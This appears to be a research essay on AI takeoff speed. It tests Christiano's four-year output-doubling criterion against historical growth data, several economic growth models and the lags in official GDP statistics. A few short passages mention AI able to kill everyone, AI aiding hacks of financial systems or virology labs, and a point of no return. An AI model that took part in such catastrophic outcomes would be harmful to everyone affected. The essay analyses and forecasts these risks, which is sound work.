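### Has growth ever jumped by more than four to one?

AI Impacts searched the historical record and found only two apparent exceptions to the four-to-one limit, both between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. In the later one, output doubled in the thousand years after 4,000 BC.

The earlier exception is less certain because estimates of output before 10,000 BC are sparse. Output doubled in the 6,000 years after that date, and there is no record of a doubling in the 24,000 years before it. AI Impacts extrapolated to fill the gap. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so at the same pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

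Davidson used Roodman's figures to calculate doubling times since 5,000 BC. The table shows his results from 200 BC onward.

| Period | Doubling time at that period's growth rate | Ratio of the previous doubling time to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BC–1100 | 1,055 years | 0.5 |
| 1100–1500 | 539 years | 2.0 |
| 1500–1820 | 223 years | 2.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 83 years | 2.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 33 years | 2.5 |
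| 1913–1940 | 31 years | 1.1 |
| 1940–1962 | 26 years | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 years | 1.7 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 years | 0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 years | 1.2 |

The ratios lie between 2 and 2.7 from 1100 to 1913 and below 2 since then. The ratio stayed well under four to one even during the Industrial Revolution, which was spread over the whole world and more than a century. But several of these periods don't contain exactly one doubling. Output grew by only about half between 1820 and 1870, for example. If we count whole doublings back from 2019 in Roodman's series, assuming even growth between the dates he lists, the highest ratio is 3, because output doubled in about 100 years up to 1871 and then again in about 33.

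The modern part of this record is reasonably solid, but the exceptions are in the older, less reliable part. AI Impacts took its estimates from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford De Long. Roodman criticizes how De Long estimated ancient incomes. De Long applied the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to societies that lived close to subsistence. His estimates show income per person rising between AD 1 and 1000, while later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show it falling slightly.

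Roodman's own series also shows output doubling between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, but this is not independent confirmation, because both series use largely the same ancient population figures. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, and that income barely rose for thousands of years afterward. The doubling therefore comes almost entirely from an estimate that the world's population rose from 7 million to 14 million.

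To show how uncertain such numbers are, Roodman borrows error ranges from a database that climate modelers use: ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Much smaller errors could remove an exception. If output in 8,000 BC was about a fifth lower than a smooth line through Roodman's estimates suggests, it had already doubled in the 4,000 years before 4,000 BC, and the later exception disappears. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* prefers figures for single countries, which are more robust but can't be used to directly test a criterion about world output.

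The long-run average is more robust. Roodman fitted a curve in which growth speeds up as output rises, and its central estimate implies that each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the next. Raising or lowering all the estimates in proportion to their error ranges keeps that figure between about 1.4 and 1.5. But we can infer little about the largest jump from an average. The curve underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it since 1960, which suggests that acceleration has come in bursts.

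Even with perfect data, the exceptions would be hard to turn into a probability. World output has doubled about sixteen times since 10,000 BC, so two exceptions make a jump of more than four to one look rare. But both exceptions belong to the spread of farming, and most of the other doublings happened when nothing like a takeoff was under way. If only transitions to a much faster kind of growth are relevant, there have been two, farming and industry, and one of them may have exceeded the ratio. If we start by treating every underlying rate as equally likely, one case in two gives a 90% range of about 14% to 86%.

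## When growth in AI would satisfy the criterion

Because AI output starts from a small base, AI could improve steadily for years and barely change world output until shortly before it transformed the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises this as an objection to the four-year criterion.

Suppose people produce $100 trillion a year, AI produces $10 billion, and AI output triples every year. AI would match human output after a little over eight years, but halfway through that period it would still produce only 1% as much as people do. Christiano replied with a model of this kind, in which a takeoff can look sudden and still satisfy his criterion.

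### AI output that triples every year

In Christiano's model, AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output fixed at 100.

| Start of year | AI output | World output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before AI matches humans | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| Three years before | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| Two years before | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
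| One year before | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| AI matches humans | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| One year after | 300 | 400 | 150% |

The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output. If human output is fixed, world output rises by 98% over the four years before that, from 101.2 to 200, so this takeoff narrowly fails the four-year criterion. Christiano said that output would more than double because he also counted ordinary growth in human output. If human output grows by 3% a year, world output rises by 119% over the four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

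The same reasoning gives the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output multiplies by m each year. If AI output is a times human output at the start of a year, world output doubles during that year when 1.03 + ma = 2(1 + a), so a = 0.97/(m − 2). For takeoff to be slow, world output at the start of that year must be at least twice what it was four years earlier, which is true if m is no more than about 3.2. If human output is fixed, the limit is just under 3.

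The multiple by which AI output grows each year also has a lower limit. If AI output only doubles each year and human output grows more slowly, total output can never double in a year, though its growth rate approaches 100%. One commenter assumed this yearly doubling of AI output to simplify Christiano's story, since it seemed to fit a criterion about one-year doublings. In this model, a steady multiple has to lie between 2 and about 3.2 for the takeoff to include a one-year doubling and count as slow.

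| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of world output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Classification | Time from the start of the first year of 5% growth to the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 213% | Slow | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 49% | 119% | Slow | 4.3 years |
| about 3.2 (the limit) | 44% | 100% | Slow, barely | 3.9 years |
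| 4 | 33% | 67% | Fast | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | Fast | 1.8 years |

The objection is right that AI contributes almost nothing to output until the last few years, even in the slow takeoffs. But a late, steep rise can still include a four-year doubling of total output, because once AI is a few percent of the economy, its output only has to triple a few times to double the total. Raising AI's growth multiple from 3 to 4 turns a slow takeoff into a fast one, but shortens the period of visible growth by only about a year.

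When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought the economic output of AI was already more than tripling each year. At that rate, the model alone would imply a fast takeoff, but he expected a slower one because the model leaves several things out.

He also mistakenly calls this the "perfect complements" model in his comment, although he has just described perfect substitutes. If AI and human work were perfect complements, like left and right shoes, output would depend on whichever was scarcer, so tripling AI would add nothing once human work was the scarcer of the two.

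### What moves the boundary

Complementarity is the most important factor missing from the simple model, in which AI and people produce the same amount together as they would separately. In practice, a programmer with an AI assistant may produce more than the two would separately. Christiano considered complementarity "obviously massive" at the time and thought even a modest amount would slow takeoff considerably.

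Suppose AI does a times as much work as people do, and world output is 100 × (1 + √a)² instead of 100 × (1 + a). When AI does as much work as people, output is then 400 instead of 200. If AI's work still triples every year, growth in the five years before the first one-year doubling is about 12%, 19%, 32%, 49% and 73%. World output quadruples over the last four of those years, so this is easily a slow takeoff. Growth stays above 5% for six years before the one-year doubling starts, compared with three in the table that holds human output fixed. With this much complementarity, the takeoff would still be slow if AI's work multiplied by anything up to about 5.6 a year.

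This formula assumes more complementarity than Christiano needed, and nobody knows how much there will be by the time AI is a large part of the economy. Christiano put perhaps a 30% chance on complementarity from "horizon length", the length of the tasks that AI can handle, being enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. An AI that does hour-long tasks well but fails at month-long ones needs people to plan the month's work, so the AI and the people are worth more together.

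But people may not stay in the process for long. Christiano acknowledged plausible arguments that full automation has large advantages over partial automation, which would keep complementarity low. A commenter who thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the total time. If an AI can finish its part of a job in a minute and a person needs a day to approve it, the company gains little from a faster AI but a lot from removing the person. The commenter said they would find slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this. Economists tend to use the same rule to argue that growth will be slow, because they expect some human steps to be hard to remove.

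The need for capital also slows takeoff. Companies can copy software quickly, but they need time to build computers and factories. AI research needs both labor and computers for large experiments, so doubling the labor alone doesn't double the rate of progress. Researchers also get in one another's way, so twice as many rarely finish the same work in half the time. Christiano didn't think any of these effects was enough on its own to make takeoff slow, but together they raise the rate of AI progress that a fast takeoff would need.

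Growth in investment may slow too. Part of AI's recent growth comes from companies spending much more each year. Increasing spending tenfold is easier for a company that spends $100 million than for one that spends $100 billion. If AI becomes transformative after spending has leveled off, its output might be growing more slowly then than it is today.

Other effects make a fast takeoff more likely. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. If half of all AI labor went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The economy would still look ordinary at that point. Suppose AI produces 0.3% as much as humans do when this feedback starts, and its output then grows tenfold each year. With human output fixed, world output grows by 2.7% in the first year, 26%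 in the second and 208% in the third. This takeoff is fast, and the second year is the only abnormal one before the economy more than doubles.

Christiano noted that wages could soften this effect. Researchers in AI might earn ten or even a hundred times the typical wage, so the same AI labor would count for more in measured output. But he doubted that payments to AI companies would reach a large fraction of GDP before AI was transformative.

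He also expected each additional AI system to become more valuable. At the time, more AI systems added little to the economy, whereas more human workers add a lot. As AI becomes able to replace workers, an extra system should become at least as valuable as an extra worker. AI's contribution to output could then accelerate even if computing power kept growing at the same rate.

For Christiano, the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how people valued speculative investments in AI. He found it easy to list applications worth trillions and thought that AI would reach that scale after five to ten more years at the growth rates of the time. This assumes that transformative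 AI does not arrive first, and he expected it in the 2030s. Someone who expects it sooner has less reason to think that weaker systems will have time to spread through the economy.

### Bottlenecks in Davidson's 2023 model

Every part of Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model includes tasks that AI cannot do, whereas Christiano's model has none. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for producing goods and services, for hardware research and for software research, each of which combines capital, human labor and AI. As developers train larger models with better algorithms, AI takes over more tasks. This speeds up research and the economy and pays for still larger models.

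When AI automates half of all tasks, people move to the other half. Twice as many people then work on each remaining task, and output can double if AI keeps up on the automated ones. There may also be far more AI workers than there were human ones, which raises output further. But the remaining human tasks still limit the total. The strictness of that limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of work on some tasks.

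If AI automates a fraction x of tasks and can do unlimited work on them, output rises by a factor of at most (1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Davidson's best guess is equivalent to σ = 2/3. Some economists use values closer to 0.3.

| Share of tasks automated | Gain if AI only keeps pace with people | Maximum gain with σ = 2/3 | Maximum gain with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
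| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 27 times |

These maximums ignore capital. In the full model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over, because more thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. This is why GDP can rise at most fourfold in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives a factor of about six and calls it a "wild guess". Unlimited labor would also speed up hardware research about a hundredfold, so technology would probably not stay fixed for long.

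Takeoff could still be fast under a fourfold limit. Fourfold growth is two doublings, and if AI caused both within two years, at least one would take a year or less. The limit matters more afterward, when the economy has to build more capital to keep growing. Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3% a year. If output quadruples with the same capital, the same saving rate makes capital grow by 27% a year. If output then rises in step with capital, it doubles about every three years. To double it in one year through investment alone, people would have to invest about two thirds of everything they produced. If output rose to the limit gradually, the economy could therefore complete a four-year doubling but not a one-year doubling until technology improved further.

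Davidson ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions to estimate the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. The median was 2.9 years, with 10% of runs giving less than 0.8 years and 10% giving more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives another set of results, with a median of 3.6 years.

Most of the speed comes from AI helping to improve AI. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, human investment alone would take about 12 years to cover the distance, and automation cuts this to about five. The median across all runs is lower still, at three years, partly because many of them assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. His own estimate, after allowing for what the model omits, was also three years, but he gave a 20% chance that it would take less than ten months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten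 years. These estimates depend on what AI could do when he made them, because he discarded runs in which it could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development.

The model also calculates world output. The doubling times in the table are Davidson's medians, and the growth rates follow from them.

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent annual growth |
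|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 169% |

On a smooth curve through these medians, world output grows by roughly 85% to 90% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. This is just short of the doubling required for a slow takeoff, so the takeoff is narrowly fast. However, the medians come from different runs at each date, so the curve doesn't describe a single simulated future. Individual runs could easily fall on either side of the boundary.

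Davidson warned that these growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. A constant delay would postpone the growth without changing its shape. If companies adopted stronger AI more quickly than weaker AI, as he thought plausible, growth would start later and then rise more steeply. Correcting the model could therefore make takeoff faster by the four-year criterion, even though it would lower growth at each date before full automation. He expected AI that could kill everyone to arrive much sooner after AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to GDP than the model predicts, and thought it might even arrive first.

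### Growth models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models disagree mainly about which tasks AI will automate and how much the remaining ones will hold back growth. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. An AI industry that automated its own research first could therefore advance a long way before world output grew much faster.

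#### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that AI hasn't automated "weak links". Their model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so these tasks limit output severely. Suppose AI did all the cognitive work that makes up a third of US GDP, and did it infinitely well, while nothing else changed. GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by half, with Davidson's value of 2/3 it would rise to 2.25 times its original level, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect modest effects and researchers who expect explosive ones comes from different assumptions about this elasticity.

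The model also covers growth over time, with automation producing new ideas and new ideas producing more automation. In one of the two versions Jones and Tonetti consider, AI continues the historical pattern of US private business, and annual growth in output per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though extremely slowly. That is almost exactly the rate needed to double output in four years but far too low to double it in one, so there would never be a one-year doubling against which to test the four-year criterion.

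In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth in output per person starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, reaches 9.6% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti offer a simpler equation as a rough guide to this version. In it, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to output, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last, and the four-year doubling starts nearly six years before the one-year doubling. This takeoff would easily count as slow, with more than a decade of unusual growth beforehand.

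The simulation starts in 2020 with growth about twice as fast as the historical trend, so it is better treated as an upper case than as a forecast from today. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, says the fastest case reaches 13% growth by 2040, which suggests the preliminary figures have since risen. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. At a steady 30% a year, output doubles in just over two and a half years.

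The historical measurements behind the model are also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies automated them. From its answers, they conclude that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in US private business. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Growth may accelerate only after a long delay, as the model predicts, but this evidence can't establish how long the delay would be.

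AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth stayed slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people must automate the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates, but an attacker only has to break one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most of the economy still depended on human work.

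#### Automated research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much faster takeoff in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which focuses on research. Their model has two kinds of feedback: better technology in one area helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

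This result probably implies a fast takeoff. If world output followed the earlier growth equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to a power of output, going from 3% growth to infinity in six years would require a power of about 5.6, far above the limit of 2 for a slow takeoff. Growth in the four years before the one-year doubling would be roughly 4%, 5%, 7% and 13%. But the simulation has several sectors that grow at different rates, so world output need not follow this equation. If automated research raised output substantially in the first year or two, there could still be time for a four-year doubling.

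Whether automated research keeps accelerating also depends on the kind of progress it makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability progress, which lets AI do more kinds of research task, from efficiency progress, which lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck, and total research capacity reaches the same kind of limit as output does in Davidson's model. If only capability improves, AI can eventually do every task, but the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential progress when ideas get harder to find. A lasting acceleration needs both, so an AI that can do all of a researcher's work isn't enough by itself to put the economy on the six-year path.

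#### Investment and capability

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links spending on AI to the tasks AI can automate, those tasks to output, and output back to spending. It includes the costs of expanding factories and computing capacity quickly, and users can add inputs in fixed supply, such as land. These costs and limits would tend to spread growth over a longer period and make a four-year doubling more likely to finish first.

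*GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios, so its growth path depends on the settings. In the standard version, an ideal planner who knows how AI will develop chooses investment for the benefit of everyone. Real companies don't know how profitable AI will be and may wait for proof. An optional setting adds this uncertainty, which can reduce early investment. Other settings change how far AI can replace people and whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good. Different settings could probably produce either a slow or a fast takeoff. The model also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its early growth rates hard to compare with official figures.

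*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it doesn't forecast economic output. Its forecast for fully automated coding is about three to five years later than that of the group's previous model, largely because it predicts a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point. Applying the four-year criterion to these dates would require assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI and build capital, and those assumptions could determine whether the criterion is met.

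### Probabilities for the four-year criterion

When Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% in 2018 to 40–50%, he had not become more worried about sudden jumps. His probability for the most abrupt scenarios kept falling and was below 10% by the time of the later estimate. If imaginary alien accountants valued AI research by its expected future benefits, he thought a fast takeoff would be fairly unlikely. (Official statistics use no such method.)

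Kokotajlo gave a fast takeoff about 85% by the doubling-time definition, when Christiano was still at 30%. Kokotajlo's estimate was lower, at 70%, under a more intuitive sense of "fast". The difference reflected how many things must happen for the economy to meet the criterion for a slow takeoff. Developers have to take at least four years to get from AI that can double world output to superintelligence. Companies have to use the AI across the economy, and regulators have to let them. All this must happen before a catastrophe, and the economy must later double in a single year.

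A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions are related. AI good enough to double world output would give companies a strong reason to use it and governments a strong reason to allow it. But if superintelligence is only three years away, weaker AI can't complete a four-year doubling before then unless growth has already started to rise.

The 57% Metaculus forecast for a slow takeoff (range 40% to 65%) probably leaves out worlds where growth never gets that fast. Kokotajlo's 85% seems to include worlds where AI ends the human economy before output ever doubles in a year, since he counted a one-year doubling as one requirement for a slow takeoff. Two people could therefore agree on how the economy would grow if humanity survived and still give very different probabilities of a fast takeoff.

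## When official statistics would reveal the acceleration

If AI output tripled every year, world growth would pass 5% about four years before the first one-year doubling began, but nobody would know it at the time. Statisticians need months to collect and correct the figures. Economists then need to rule out a temporary boom, which has sometimes taken them years.

### From output to published figures

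The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, publishes its first estimate about 30 days after each quarter ends, a second after 60 days and a third after 90. It updates the figures every fall and overhauls them about every five years, because the best sources, such as tax records, can take years to arrive. BEA (2026), the agency's review of its own reliability, found that the annual rate of growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates from 2000 to 2024. Later corrections are larger, and BEA (2023) put the average gap between the first and latest estimates at 1.2 points, though the current quarterly estimates showed the correct direction of change 95% of the time.

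Revisions in 2026 were of this size. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth in the third quarter at 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 4.3% about a month later. For the second quarter, the third estimate of growth was 2.2%, 0.7 points higher than the second estimate. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. A lasting rise of one point could easily go unnoticed for a year or more.

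World figures come out less often. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) appears twice a year, in spring and fall, with shorter updates in January and July. The April 2026 edition used data available through April 1, so a spring edition can include a first estimate of the previous year's growth about three months after that year ends. The IMF then keeps revising the estimate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected world growth of 3.2% for 2025, and a year later the IMF's figure was 3.5%. Part of that difference is forecast error, since the IMF made the projection before 2025 ended, and part is revision.

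Measured world growth also depends on how countries are weighted, which Christiano's criterion doesn't specify. The IMF's headline figure weights them by purchasing power, so a haircut in India counts as much as the same haircut in Ohio. Weighting by market exchange rates gives rich countries a larger share. The United States is about 15% of the world economy by purchasing power and about a quarter at market exchange rates. If US growth jumped to 20% while everyone else stayed at 3%, world growth would be about 5.5% with purchasing power weights and about 7% with market exchange rates.

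### How long a new trend takes to detect

Economists were slow to recognize the big changes in US productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s. Annual growth in output per hour was about 3% until the mid-1960s, fell to about 1.5% in the 1970s, and rose to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that economists published at the time.

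The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the long-run trend at 2.8% in 1970. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown. The acceleration of the 1990s began around the middle of the decade, but the average professional forecast of the trend was 1.6% in 1995 and only 1.7% in 1999. It jumped to 2.4% in 2000.

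Bad data caused much of the second delay. In early 1997 the official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7% in 1996. By early 1999 that figure had been revised to 2.5%. The acceleration did not yet appear in the official figures in 1997, so forecasters could not have seen it by studying them more carefully.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts very well. Each year, the forecaster compares the latest growth figure with the existing estimate of the trend and moves the estimate 11.5% of the way toward the new figure:

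new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

The fraction is small because most past surprises were temporary. The table applies the rule to world output, assuming that growth has long been 3% and then moves permanently to a new rate, and that the data have no noise or revisions.

| Years since the change | Estimated trend if growth rises to 4% | Estimated trend if growth rises to 20% |
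|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 15.0% |

The rule closes half the gap in a little under six years in both cases. But a shift to 20% raises the estimate by two percentage points in the first year, about twice as much as forecasters raised theirs in the decade after 1995. Nobody would keep using the rule at that point, because it works when changes in the trend are about as big as the ordinary ups and downs, and growth of 20% would be far outside that range.

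Edge and colleagues report that the yearly swings in US productivity growth have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of roughly 1.5 points, about the same size as the shifts themselves. If world growth is equally noisy, the average of n years of growth has a standard error of 1.5/√n points. By this rough test, a rise from 3% to 4% would take nine years to stand out by two standard errors, a common threshold. A rise to 20% would stand out in the first year, because 17 points is more than eleven standard deviations.

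Economists' slow response in the 1970s and 1990s is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a takeoff in full swing, though a better one to how they would respond in the early years, when growth has risen by only a percentage point or two.

### Recognition if AI output triples every year

The tripling model passes through both stages. Suppose that each year human output grows by 3% and AI output triples, and that the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2040 (an arbitrary date). Suppose also that a reliable figure for each year's world growth comes out three months after the year ends.

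| Year | World growth | Time from publication to the start of the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 3.9% | 3.75 years |
| 2036 | 5.6% | 2.75 years |
| 2037 | 10.4% | 1.75 years |
| 2038 | 23% | 9 months |
| 2039 | 52% | None: the doubling started 3 months earlier |

Growth in 2035 would look like that of a good year. Growth in 2036 would attract press coverage, but world output grew faster in 1964. Growth of 10.4% would exceed that of any year on record, and it could not be explained as recovery from a slump. The first unmistakable annual figure would therefore appear about 1.75 years before the one-year doubling begins. The first 12-month period with growth above 5% would begin 4.3 years before the doubling, so more than half of the visible acceleration would be over by the time that figure appears.

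The 5.6% figure might convince people who already expected a takeoff, which would give them an extra year of warning. They would also be more likely to raise false alarms, since an ordinary boom can produce the same figure.

The 1.75 years depends partly on the calendar. In this model, growth over twelve months first reaches 10% just over two years before the one-year doubling starts. If the doubling starts in January 2040, those twelve months almost coincide with calendar 2037, which is close to the best case. If the twelve months instead end just after New Year, the calendar-year figure falls slightly short of 10%, and the next annual figure comes out only about ten months before the doubling starts. Quarterly figures from large economies would remove most of this problem. If growth over the past four quarters were updated every three months, with the same publication delay, the acceleration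 could be recognized between 1.6 and 1.8 years before the doubling starts.

The recognition date is similar for other smooth takeoffs. If the growth rate multiplies by 1.93 each year, which only just counts as slow, annual growth also reaches about 10% in the third year before the doubling, so the date is the same. Revisions hardly matter by then, because a downward correction of 1.2 points would leave 10.4% growth above 9%, whereas it could turn 5.6% into an unremarkable 4.4%.

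The "slow" takeoff with three normal years and then a year of 83% growth gives much less warning. Its first abnormal annual figure appears three months after the one-year doubling has begun. Quarterly data would reveal the acceleration much earlier, because output would rise by about 16% in the first abnormal quarter. If the largest economies published that figure a month after the quarter ended, people would have eight months before the one-year doubling began. In the shortest case without slowdowns, a similar delay would reduce the warning from ten months to about six.

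All these periods end when the one-year doubling starts. A measure of useful warning has to end instead at the point of no return, which could come earlier or later.

### How price indexes could hide the growth

The calculation also assumes that real GDP captures what AI produces. Statisticians can't add software to houses directly, so they weight each by its price. When relative prices change a lot, the growth rate depends heavily on which year's prices they use.

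Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on housing. AI then greatly increases software output while the amount of housing stays the same. People soon have most of the software they want, so each tenfold increase in output cuts the price of software, relative to housing, to a hundredth of what it was. If software output grows by a factor of q, total output grows by a factor of (q + 1)/2 at the old prices and (q² + q)/(q² + 1) at the new ones. If statisticians updated the weights continuously as prices fell, the factor would be 2q/(q + 1).

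| Increase in software output | Total output at old prices | Total output with continuously updated prices | Total output at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 5.5 | × 1.82 | × 1.09 |
| 100 times | × 50.5 | × 1.98 | × 1.01 |
| 10,000 times | × 5,000 | × 2.00 | × 1.0001 |

If statisticians measure growth at the prices that hold after a technology has spread, the goods it transformed have become cheap and carry little weight, so the growth curve mostly tracks the goods it didn't transform. At those prices, the bigger the software revolution, the less growth there seems to have been. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses this effect to challenge the inference that AI will arrive smoothly because real GDP grew smoothly through several earlier technological upheavals. Even after a massive jump in AI, he argues, something would remain scarce, such as paintings by the old masters,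 and it would dominate the figures.

This is right about the direction of the bias, but US statisticians compare each period with the next using prices from both, then link the results in a chain, rather than recalculating all past growth at today's prices. If AI's effects spread over several years, their method gives something close to the middle column. If software output rose a hundredfold in a single period, the method would give the geometric mean of the outer columns, or about sevenfold growth. A sudden jump could therefore be very visible when it happened.

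The middle column has a different drawback because even unlimited software can only double total output. Such an economy could complete a four-year doubling and then never have a one-year doubling, however good AI became, unless AI also learned to build houses. The figures would also be nearly the same for a tenfold increase in software and a ten-thousandfold one, although the second might involve far more powerful AI.

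New products make an acceleration harder to detect in official statistics. The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation has an ambiguous effect on measured growth once it also brings new goods. Automation lets the economy make more of what it already makes, which raises measured growth. It may also speed up the invention of new goods, which GDP counts at roughly what people pay for them. If someone spends $1,000 on a medical treatment that didn't exist last year and $1,000 less on restaurants, measured output hardly changes, even if that person would have paid $50,000 for the treatment. If full automation shifts enough spending toward new goods, life could change enormously while measured growth stayed modest.

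Valuing output at old prices doesn't solve this problem. Trammell's counterexample is the invention of a cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it. Caviar output would soar, and so would GDP measured at caviar's old luxury price, but people would mostly be using the caviar to drive to work. When the economy changes this much, a single growth figure can be misleadingly high or low.

A large increase in the output of everything is much harder to hide. Any reasonable index gives a growth rate between those of the slowest-growing and fastest-growing goods, so if every major category of output doubled, measured output would double whatever prices were used. An economy of automated factories that build more factories would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, which governments and companies already count in physical units. Statisticians would not report 3% growth for such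 an economy, though they might disagree about whether it had grown by 60% or 90%.

This reply works well for a takeoff that has reached the physical economy. It offers little reassurance about the period when AI is transforming software and research but people still build houses. An AI system could become dangerous then.

### Adoption costs and closed sectors

New technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer all required companies to reorganize at considerable expense. Suppose a company moves five of its 100 workers from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall by about 5%. The redesign is an investment, but national accounts record little of it as output, so the company appears less productive. When the redesign later increases sales, measured productivity rises with little recorded investment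 to explain it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

A J-curve could delay recognition in the tripling scenario. If companies moved an extra 2% of all workers into projects that don't yet add to measured output in both 2036 and 2037, growth would be about two percentage points lower in each year. It would fall to about 3.6% in 2036, which looks normal, and to about 8.4% in 2037, not far above the 1964 peak of 7.3%. Cautious economists might wait for the 2038 figure, which would appear only nine months before the one-year doubling. The J-curve couldn't hide growth of 23% or 52%, though, because companies can't move that many people out of production.

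Regulation could keep AI's abilities from showing up in GDP for longer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world in which governments stop AI from changing housing or medicine. Its author wants a term for a path where AI tools are very strong but aren't making everybody rich, and doubts that the forces keeping AI out of housing would also keep it out of AI safety research. In such a world, GDP could badly understate both the danger and people's ability to respond to it.

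### World growth and AI in late 2026

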